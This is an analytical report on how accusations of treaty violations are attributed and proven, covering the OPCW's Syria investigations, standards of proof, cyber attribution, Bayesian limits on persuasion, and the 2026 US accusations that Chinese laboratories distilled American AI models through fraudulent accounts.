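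But Russia's last veto is hard to reconcile with a wish for reform. Japan's draft would have extended the investigation for a month while the UN Secretary-General proposed changes to its structure and methods. In the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), Haley says this part of the draft was virtually identical to a passage in Russia's own. Russia vetoed it anyway, and the investigation's mandate expired that night.

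### The vote of June 2018

No country has a veto in the OPCW, so Britain took the question there. Britain and 11 other countries asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The Conference met on 26 and 27 June, less than four months after the Salisbury poisoning. Members voted down five amendments and then adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

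The treaty requires a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. Britain therefore needed 71 of the 106 votes for or against, and it received 82. Syria's ambassador later pointed out that 82 is less than half of the 193 members. Sixty-one members neither voted nor abstained.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, adopted in 2018, instructs the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The identification team started work a year later. It may examine only incidents where the fact-finding mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and only if the earlier investigators had not reported on them. As the disarmament blog The Trench noted, this excludes the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, the deadliest chemical attack of the war, because the OPCW formed the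 fact-finding mission only in April 2014.

Two days after the vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry set out its legal case in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018). It argued that the treaty gives no part of the OPCW the power to assign blame. Members could add that power only by amending the treaty under Article XV, the ministry said, because otherwise a majority would be imposing commitments that the others had never accepted. It also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is part of that power. In *Explanation of Vote* (2018), Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh, called the decision politicised and said it had no basis in the treaty.

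Under Article XV, a single negative vote defeats an amendment. If Russia was right, it had a veto in The Hague as well as in New York, and Syria had one in The Hague too. That gives Russia a strong motive for making the argument but doesn't make the argument wrong.

The decision's supporters relied mainly on Article VIII, which lets the Conference take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues" within the treaty's scope and requires it to review compliance. A conference could hardly review compliance with a ban on chemical weapons without ever asking who had used them. The decision also cites the rule that a report on alleged use must include any information that might help identify the weapon's origin. That rule comes close to authorising attribution, but knowing where a chemical came from does not necessarily show who used it. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, later added that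 the Conference's own rules let it decide what falls within its competence.

Russia's strongest argument is that if two-thirds of those voting can interpret the treaty and also decide the limits of their own competence, the minority has no legal protection against further new powers. Its weakest is that attribution is a matter for the Security Council. The UN Charter reserves binding coercive measures for the Council, but the International Court of Justice and UN human rights inquiries attribute acts to states without asking the Council first.

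The team also limits itself to factual findings about who did something. Its fifth report, OPCW (2026), leaves legal findings about whether the act was wrongful to member states and courts. The team identified four alleged perpetrators at Douma, for example, but the OPCW did not publish their names, according to Deutsch (2023), *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*. The distinction between factual and legal findings makes little difference in practice, because dropping chlorine on a block of flats is never lawful. On balance the supporters have the better reading of the treaty, but no court has ruled on it.

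### The Security Council meeting of February 2023

When the Council met to discuss the Douma report, Russia began by objecting to the presence of Santiago Oñate-Laborde, the team's coordinator, and said that it would neither question him nor respond to him. Nebenzia declared that for Russia the team did not exist. He blamed the OPCW's Executive Council for creating it, although the Conference had done so. He then spent much of his speech on the chain of custody, the witnesses and the cylinders, as if the evidence mattered after all. TASS's *OPCW’s findings on Syria’s Douma incident beyond any criticism* quotes him dismissing the team's members the same day as "lawyers" without a chemical education. (The headline is presumably a mistranslation of "beneath criticism".)

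China objected almost entirely on legal grounds. Its representative said that creating the team went beyond the treaty and broke with the OPCW's tradition of consensus, and offered no view on who had attacked Douma. Avoiding that question may be the most useful feature of such an objection. A government that wants neither to defend a chemical attack nor to offend the state accused of one can say that the wrong body investigated it. Brazil took a milder version of this position, saying that ultimate responsibility for attribution rested with the Security Council, though it also promised to study the report. The United Arab Emirates said that the report raised further questions.

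Arias defended the team's legality and methods at length. He was about to explain why the investigators had ruled out staging when the Council's president interrupted him, because the interpreters were only available until one o'clock. The meeting ended without a vote.

### How much proof is enough

Arias had said that the team followed the "highest standards" and "best practices" of international investigations, and Syria's ambassador asked him that day where in the convention he had found those words. The question was fair, because the convention contains neither phrase. It also sets no standard of proof for naming a perpetrator, so the team chose its own.

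The team chose "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN inquiries often explain the phrase as what would persuade an ordinarily prudent person. Arias said he had a list of at least 20 international bodies that used it. Some allegations fail to meet this standard. OPCW (2024) describes two from 2017 on which the fact-finding mission declined to make a finding, because the reports contradicted one another and important information was missing. But the standard allows for some doubt, and Arias overstated it when he told the Council that the team's method led to "incontestable conclusions".

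Intelligence agencies use a different system. American analysts express probability in set phrases, so that "likely" means 55 to 80% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. They also state high, moderate or low confidence, which describes the quality of their sources and reasoning. Readers easily confuse probability with confidence. In January 2017 American agencies published a judgment that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in it and the NSA had moderate confidence, so they agreed on the conclusion but not on how well the evidence supported it. British analysts use a similar scale, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%. After Theresa May said it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible for the Salisbury poisoning, Russian officials repeatedly used the phrase to mock accusations made without proof.

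The International Court of Justice demands much more when the charge is grave. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's accusation of genocide against Serbia, the court required evidence that was "fully conclusive", and applied the same standard to whether Serbia was responsible for the killers' acts. An earlier case, decided in 2003, was closer to technical attribution. In 1988 an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those on mines found on an Iranian vessel the year before. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept that Iran had laid the mine.

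The court can be more flexible about proof when one side controls the evidence. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not prove who had laid them, but the court held that Albania, which watched that coast closely, must have known about them and should have given a warning. It reasoned that a state shut out of another's territory may rely more on indirect evidence, as long as the inference leaves "no room for reasonable doubt". Investigators face the same difficulty when a government keeps them out, though the OPCW's team chose not to draw any inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate.

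When a treaty sets no standard of proof, the accused state can choose one after seeing the result. Russia asked for "incontrovertible" evidence in 2017, which hardly any investigation in a war zone could supply. Accusers can also overstate a finding. The American representative told the Council in 2023 that the facts of Douma were "not in dispute", although several governments there disputed them. Two competent bodies could also apply different standards to the same evidence and disagree without either making a mistake. A court that required fully conclusive proof might have accepted that chlorine killed people in Douma but hesitated over whose helicopter had dropped it.

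Under the standard inspection agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. The board does not need proof that the state built a bomb. A government that shuts inspectors out makes such a finding more likely, and the board made one about North Korea in 1993 after it refused inspectors access. But the finding establishes less than proof of diversion would, because an innocent but secretive state could receive the same one.

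### Cyberattacks

No one has a mandate, even a disputed one, to make findings about cyberattacks, but states have agreed on a brief standard for accusations. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that "accusations of organizing and implementing wrongful acts brought against States should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an attack to a state's territory or equipment may not be enough to hold that state responsible. The General Assembly called on members to be guided by the group's report, and a second expert group repeated the wording in 2021.

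The sentence is not binding, and it does not specify what counts as substantiation or who must be shown the evidence. Western governments read it narrowly. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds to an attack. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same position in 2018, and France, the Netherlands and Germany later published similar views. This is probably correct as law, but a state that blames the wrong state and retaliates with measures that would otherwise be illegal has itself broken international law.

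China and Russia treat the sentence as a demand for proof. Lin Jian took that position in August 2026 when he complained that the American statement lacked factual evidence. China has not fully met the same demand in its own charge against the NSA over the National Time Service Center.

Several people have proposed an international body to fill the gap. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" and an independent organisation, comparable to the IAEA, that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. That June the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Stateless Attribution* by John Davis and colleagues, which Microsoft had commissioned. *Stateless Attribution* proposed a consortium of technical experts from universities, companies and research organisations, but not governments, because they carry out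 many of the attacks. The consortium would investigate major incidents and publish its evidence, methods and level of confidence so that other experts could check the work.

In 2020 the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt asked whether states would want an international mechanism for attributing cyberattacks. The states with the most to gain are those that cannot trace sophisticated attacks themselves. The few that can, such as the United States, have less reason to share their intelligence, accept somebody else's standard of proof or give up control over when to accuse. Those few also hold much of the evidence the mechanism would need.

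The most serious problem is that a consortium like RAND's could seldom show that a government had ordered a break-in. It could study malware and servers, and perhaps identify the group responsible, but the link to a government usually depends on secret intelligence. Its typical report would therefore name a group and leave the state's role open, and a guilty government could claim that the report cleared it. RAND's proposal also depends on experts whom everyone trusts. Chinese authorities have already attacked Microsoft and Lumen over their Pentagon contracts, and Western governments would be equally suspicious of the Chinese company 360. Still, the consortium could have settled some disputes that don't depend on secret intelligence, such as whether the five internet addresses that China's virus centre linked to the Dark Power gang were significant.

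In July 2025 a UN working group open to all members agreed by consensus to create a "Global Mechanism" on cybersecurity, with a first session due by March 2026. It is a permanent forum where governments can discuss rules, law and help for poorer countries. It also takes decisions by consensus, and its founding terms do not allow it to examine an incident or name a culprit. A separate UN convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, helps police forces share electronic evidence for criminal cases but creates no body to judge states.

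### Unanimous and majority bodies

The two Syrian investigations had almost the same task. Russia had helped create the Joint Investigative Mechanism in a unanimous vote, so it could not plausibly call the body illegal, but a single veto was enough to end the mechanism. No single state can veto the identification team, which has issued five reports since 2020. Russia has rejected all of them, but the OPCW's members still relied on the first when they suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions.

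After the fall of Bashar al-Assad, whose government had refused to recognise the team, Syria's new authorities let the investigators into the country and gave them documents. This was the first cooperation the team had received from Damascus, although neither the treaty nor the team's mandate had changed. In its fifth report, from January 2026, the team concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces, dropped chlorine on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 and injured 35 named people. In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. Its sister outlet Sputnik reported that Russia's mission welcomed the agreement.

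A majority can therefore create a lasting body over a great power's objections. An agreement between two rivals, such as the United States and China, would have no majority, so both would have to accept any body it created, and either could refuse to renew it. The joint investigation lapsed in 2017 because its mandate had an expiry date and Russia could block renewal alone. If the Council had created a permanent body in 2015, Russia would have needed nine votes to close it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed the closure.

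## Why strong evidence can leave a rival unconvinced

Suppose the United States and China created a joint body, and it found that one of them had trained an AI model above an agreed limit. The accused government might reject the finding to hide its guilt. But an honest official in a friendly government could also read the evidence carefully and still doubt it. Probability theory explains how this can happen and roughly how far evidence can change such an official's view.

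### How suspicion limits what evidence can do

Suppose the official thinks there is a 5% chance of a violation before the accuser produces the data centre's logs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19.

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

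The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The most helpful assumption for the accuser is that a real violation would be certain to produce these logs, which makes the first probability 1. Call the second probability *f*. It is the official's estimate of the chance of seeing such logs with no violation at all, because somebody made an error or fabricated them. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 1/f, so the official's belief can't exceed

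prior ÷ (prior + (1 − prior) × f)

where the prior is the starting belief of 5%. At f = 0.2 this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.24, or about 21%. The official now takes the charge more seriously and still thinks it is probably false.

| f | Highest belief after one source | Highest belief after two independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 99.8% |

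f depends on the official as well as on the logs. Someone in an allied government who trusted the accuser, with a prior of 50% and an f of 0.02, could reach 98% from the same file. Each would find the other's conclusion perverse, although both had reasoned correctly.

The value of f combines the official's doubts about the accuser's honesty and about its instruments. Suppose the official sees a 15% chance that the accuser would fabricate evidence and, if it didn't, a 6% chance that its instruments would produce a false reading. Then f is about 0.2, and the official's belief can reach at most 21%. Perfect instruments would raise that limit only to 26%. Reducing the suspicion of fabrication to 1% instead would raise it to 43%, and making both changes would raise it to 84%. Better instruments therefore add little until the rival has less reason to suspect the people who run them.

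These limits are also generous, because real violations don't always leave evidence. If the official thinks a real violation would produce such logs only 40% of the time, their belief stays below 10% at f = 0.2.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through the same reasoning in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). Researchers had reported that a woman named Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, when chance alone predicts about 7,420. That is more than 25 standard deviations from chance, which rules out luck. Jaynes still didn't conclude that she was telepathic, because the researchers might have made recording errors, left out her bad days or invented the data, and he thought each of these was more likely. A higher score would only have strengthened his belief that something had gone wrong with the experiment.

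Jaynes and a colleague once had the same problem as the telepathy researchers. Their method extracted so much more detail from certain physical signals than the usual one that other scientists didn't believe them. They won people over by giving away the software, so that doubters could run it on data they chose themselves. Kaspersky did something similar when it published the hashes from Olympic Destroyer.

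The next section of the book, which Stults (2009) reproduced in *Converging and diverging views*, applies the argument to politics. People in a political dispute receive only somebody's claim that a thing happened, and Jaynes thought that the prior probability of deception in politics is always very high. New information can therefore drive two reasonable people further apart. One reader of Stults's post objected that even a dishonest opponent is a little more likely to make a claim if it is true, so hearing the claim should never reduce one's belief in it. That is usually right, except when the evidence seems likelier to come from a forger than from a real violation. For example, an official who expects a competent cheat to wipe the logs might find a complete and tidy set suspicious.

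### When several sources agree

In the table, a second source at f = 0.2 takes the official from 21% to 57%, but only if the two sources are independent, meaning that whatever might have corrupted one would not have corrupted the other. A rival who fears that a government is lying will not see two of its agencies as independent. If half of the official's doubt concerns something both sources share, two sources yield about 32%, and adding more sources with the same weakness could not raise the figure past about 34%.

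Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how likely a suspect is to be guilty when every eyewitness picks him from a police line-up. They used earlier experiments in which witnesses missed the real culprit 48% of the time, and estimated that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the police had run the line-up badly, in which case 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect whether or not he was guilty. If the odds of guilt were even at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After a few witnesses, the probability began to fall, because perfect agreement among fallible people is a sign of a biased line-up. Even with a one in ten thousand chance of a badly run line-up, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

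A similar calculation shows that many modest clues can be more persuasive than one impressive one. In *A defense of Columbo* (2010), the physicist Giulio D'Agostini describes a witness who lies about one time in six. The chance of a lie reduces a clue's likelihood ratio from about 13 to about 4. Weaker clues lose much less. Ten independent clues with an f of 0.5 each, none of them convincing alone, could together raise the sceptical official's probability from 5% to 98%. Investigators therefore have reason to collect evidence of different kinds from different owners, even when they already have something that looks decisive.

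### What Iraq did to later accusations

A government's past mistakes also raise f. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while it was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. That mistake did little lasting damage. The false US claim in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction did far more.

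On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs. "These are not assertions," he said. The United States and its allies invaded the following month. The team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles, and in 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

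Powell had cited four sources for one of his most alarming claims, that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Most of the detail came from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence was handling him, and the CIA had not questioned him itself. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had already labeled another of the four a fabricator. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story. The four sources seemed like strong corroboration to anyone who assumed each was reliable and independent.

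The IAEA caught a different error before the war. The United States had given it documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. On 7 March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. It had established this in only about a month, while American agencies had held copies since the previous autumn.

The Iraq episode still affected British politics in August 2013. After the sarin attack on Ghouta, British intelligence judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. Prime Minister David Cameron told parliament that the episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and the House of Commons refused to support military action by 285 votes to 272. Some members opposed it for other reasons, such as its unclear aims, so the vote doesn't measure how many disbelieved the intelligence. UN inspectors confirmed weeks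 later that somebody had used sarin on a large scale.

Accusers can also rebuild trust. In early 2022 the United States published intelligence about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. At a State Department briefing, a reporter who asked for proof brought up the Iraqi weapons. Russia invaded three weeks later. According to National Intelligence University (2024), policymakers have suggested that such "prebunking", exposing an adversary's plans in advance, could be a model for dealing with China. It is a good way to lower f because the public can see whether a forecast comes true, but later events seldom show whether a claim about who ordered a computer break-in was right.

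### Sincere doubt and strategic denial

The official in these examples doesn't know whether the violation took place, but the accused government often does. A guilty government learns nothing from better evidence, which only makes the violation harder to deny. An innocent government knows the charge is false, so strong evidence will convince it only that someone made a mistake or framed it. Some governments don't know about a violation because a contractor or military unit acted without telling them, and they could learn something from an investigation.

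Guilty and innocent governments both deny, so a bystander learns almost nothing from a denial, whose likelihood ratio is close to 1. How a government denies is more informative. A sincere doubter should be able to say what would change its mind, such as a portion of the sample or a chance to rerun the analysis, and should accept the answer when it arrives. Syria promised an investigation of the Douma cylinders and never produced one. In the Volt Typhoon affair, China's virus centre gave explanations that contradicted each other, while Chinese officials reportedly hinted at responsibility in private. This test is imperfect because a guilty government can ask for reasonable-sounding evidence that it knows the accuser cannot release.

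When the accused denies what it knows to be true, the evidence is meant for governments deciding whether to join sanctions, and for the voters those governments answer to. These audiences can be persuaded, but they may have reasons not to look closely. A country that depends on trade with the accused can find it convenient to call the evidence inconclusive.

### Whether evidence and messenger change opinions

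Most experiments on this question have tested members of the public, many of them American, and few have dealt with attribution directly. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Every student read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each group thought the study it agreed with was better done, and reported being more sure of its original view afterwards.

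Facts generally move people a little towards the truth, even when the facts are unwelcome. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that made people more wrong. An earlier paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, *When Corrections Fail* (2010), reported a correction that did. They gave 130 students a mock news article that quoted President Bush on the danger of Iraqi weapons reaching terrorists, and some versions added that American inspectors had found no stockpiles. About a third of the conservatives who read the uncorrected article agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons before the invasion, compared with about two-thirds of those who read the correction. But this is much weaker evidence, because the experiment included only a few dozen conservatives and the effect didn't appear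 overall in a follow-up.

Who makes a claim also matters. For *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Joseph Grieco and colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical military intervention in East Timor. Backing from Congress or an international organisation raised support, particularly among people with little confidence in the president. The formula predicts this, because a second opinion is most useful to someone who distrusts the first. In a 2017 study, Sarah Kreps and Debak Das asked Americans about hypothetical cyberattacks. Support for several kinds of retaliation rose when both political parties agreed on who was responsible, although American deaths had a much larger effect on support for air strikes.

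None of these experiments showed people in rival countries the same technical finding while changing only the name of the investigating body. Such an experiment would be the most useful test for designing a verification system. It would still be weak evidence of how governments would react, because they have their own intelligence services and interests that survey respondents lack.

Expert opinion can shift when more evidence comes out. When the United States blamed North Korea in December 2014 for hacking Sony Pictures, many security specialists were sceptical. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) note in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* that the doubts lasted until further evidence emerged, some of it from the FBI. In January 2015 the FBI's director said that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide internet addresses that only North Koreans used. Later that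 month the New York Times reported that the NSA had gained access to North Korean networks before the attack. The report made the American charge more credible, but it also gave North Korea reason to look for the intruder.

### Why accusers hold evidence back

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this trade-off the disclosure dilemma. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), they argue that a state which publishes intelligence benefits from incriminating the violator but incurs "adaptation costs" when its targets change their behaviour. For example, after Germany released drone photographs of atrocities in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to go back to the mass graves and destroy the evidence. There is no dilemma if the targets cannot adapt or already know how the accuser is watching them.

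In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the classic case of successful disclosure, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won broad support. An internal CIA memo from March 1963, which Carnegie and Carson quote in a draft chapter of the book, complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States kept quiet about clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop the programme.

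One compromise is to publish the conclusion without the sensitive details. Intelligence agencies have a standard format for this, the "tearline", which is the part of a report that officials have approved for release. It works well between agencies that trust each other. But the missing details are the ones that would have lowered f for a suspicious reader, and the accuser has an incentive to lie.

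Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that can keep secrets. A state gives the body raw intelligence, the body checks it, and other states see only the body's conclusion. Their main example is the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The United States withheld evidence until the tribunal adopted rules to protect it, then handed over intelligence that helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for confidential information.

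Such a body shifts a sceptical government's doubt from whether the accuser is lying to whether the body can be fooled or captured. That helps only if the government trusts the body more than the accuser, and Russia did not have that trust in the OPCW's identification team. The accuser also chooses what to send the body. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that states can share or withhold intelligence to influence who comes under scrutiny, so even genuine evidence may give a distorted picture. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, concluded in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that sharing intelligence carries risks for both intelligence agencies and verification bodies, but that verification ultimately depends on it.

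States may also keep quiet about violations to protect the rule being broken. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken a rule by revealing how many states are cheating and making the cheats look more threatening to their neighbours. They suggest that governments which understand this publicise violations selectively. Such restraint may sometimes be wise, but it gives an accused state a fair reason to ask why it was singled out.

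### What formal models say about blame

Edwards and colleagues analysed when it pays to accuse at all. In their "blame game", one state decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame it. The attacker may be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or it may not be, and the victim may not know which. A victim who doesn't know should blame the attacker only if it puts the probability that the attacker is vulnerable above

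(C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here C is the loss from blaming an attacker who turns out not to be vulnerable, g is the gain from blaming one who is, and n is the loss from saying nothing. If C is 4, g is 2 and n is 1, the threshold for accusing is 50%. If a public outcry raises n to 3, the threshold drops to about 17%. A government under pressure at home should therefore accuse on much weaker grounds, and foreign observers who see the pressure have reason to discount the accusation.

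In this model an attacker who isn't vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's evidence. The victim can deter only vulnerable attackers, by making attacks less rewarding or blame more painful, and Edwards and colleagues conclude that improving one's own attribution is rarely worthwhile. They use this to explain why Syria did not at first acknowledge Israel's strike on its nuclear facility, let alone blame Israel for it. They also find that a wide gap in attribution ability is dangerous, because the state that cannot trace attacks may decide to strike first. Shared monitoring that helped both sides might therefore be safer than a contest to build the best private system. The model's weakness here is that the victim never knowingly accuses an innocent state, whereas much of a rival's f consists of the fear of such an accusation.

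Baliga and colleagues studied a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only imperfect signals of who attacked. The defender retaliates when it is confident enough that a particular attacker is guilty. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran would have impunity.

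In this model, some improvements, such as fewer false alarms, always strengthen deterrence, but others can weaken it. In one example with a single attacker, an ambiguous signal appears 75% of the time after an attack and 25% of the time when nothing has happened. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure it was attacked. Because the signal is three times as likely after an attack, the attacker can attack up to a quarter of the time before retaliation becomes worthwhile, and in equilibrium it attacks exactly that often.

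Now the defender learns to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. It can be certain about those attacks, but the ambiguous signal now appears after only half of attacks, so its likelihood ratio falls to 2. Because a real attack might well have contained the snippet, the defender grows more reluctant to act without it. The attacker responds by attacking more often, a third of the time, even though the defender has strictly better information.

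Detecting more attacks can backfire in a similar way. In another example, Iran suspects Israel and Saudi Arabia and will retaliate only if it is 75% sure who attacked. It starts to notice Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but many of them look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust a signal that used to prove Saudi guilt, so it stops retaliating when it sees that signal, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes even the signal that pointed to Israel too uncertain to act on. Israel used to attack in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half, but both end up attacking every time.

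These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, since a secret improvement can only help the defender. They also assume that the defender decides how to respond case by case, after the event. If it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation, every attacker attacks less, although the best policy may be to respond less often to the most ambiguous signals. Parties to a treaty could do something similar by agreeing beforehand what would follow from a weak finding and from a strong one.

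The model also leaves out persuasion, because its defender only has to convince itself before retaliating. A government that needs other countries to join its sanctions has to convince them too, and they may start with lower priors and higher values of f.

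## Attribution disputes over AI systems in 2026

For much of 2026, American companies, and later the American government, accused Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling American models. *Distillation* is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. This is the closest case so far to a dispute over compliance with an AI agreement. No state has accused another of breaking such an agreement, because none exists.

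In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a smaller one to imitate the answers, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models. The accusers object to Chinese laboratories distilling other companies' models without permission, through false accounts.

### Seven months of accusations

On 23 February Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories had allegedly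 bought access through resellers.

The next accusation was against Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a 10 June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, and linked them to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory.

In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on many tests. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot on X of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions could follow within weeks (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi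 K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the US government's formal case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

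Two days later Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accused seven laboratories. It gave counts for five:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
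| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic chose the periods, so the totals are hard to compare, but DeepSeek's daily average was well above Moonshot's. The June letter's figures for Alibaba average about 640,000 a day, well under half the September figure. Outsiders can't tell whether the traffic grew a great deal over the summer or Anthropic got better at recognising it.

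On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a distillation campaign, and it linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

The accusers claim that somebody misused accounts, that a particular laboratory was behind it, and that the copied outputs explain how good the laboratory's models are. The evidence gets weaker with each claim.

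### Misused accounts

Anthropic's evidence for the misuse is its own server records. It published totals, dates and descriptions of the traffic, but no account details, internet addresses or logs. It could have published more. In the September report, the case just before distillation covers a network of fake dating apps and lists the operators' domains, a network address and the names of their apps. The distillation section has no such list, although Anthropic had ended its February post by promising "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Anthropic said it had shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Publishing addresses that innocent customers also use could do harm, and publication would show the accused laboratories how they were detected.

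Outsiders can still check a good part of this claim, because the market in illicit access is fairly open. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described suppliers who register Anthropic accounts in bulk and provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. Some agents travel to poor countries to recruit real people to pass the identity checks. A researcher could buy access from a reseller and see whether it works. Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen credit cards, which the cardholders and their banks could confirm.

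China's government has called the American charges groundless, but the replies reported from its ministries do not say whether the accounts existed.

### The laboratory behind the accounts

Resellers make the first claim believable, but they also make the second harder to prove because they sit between Claude and whoever is sending the requests. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. In September it said that some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The account that sent a request therefore doesn't show which laboratory was behind it.

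Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the accounts by matching IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. It reported tracing some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and finding details in Moonshot's accounts that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans, and reported that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic said unnamed industry partners had seen some of the same activity.

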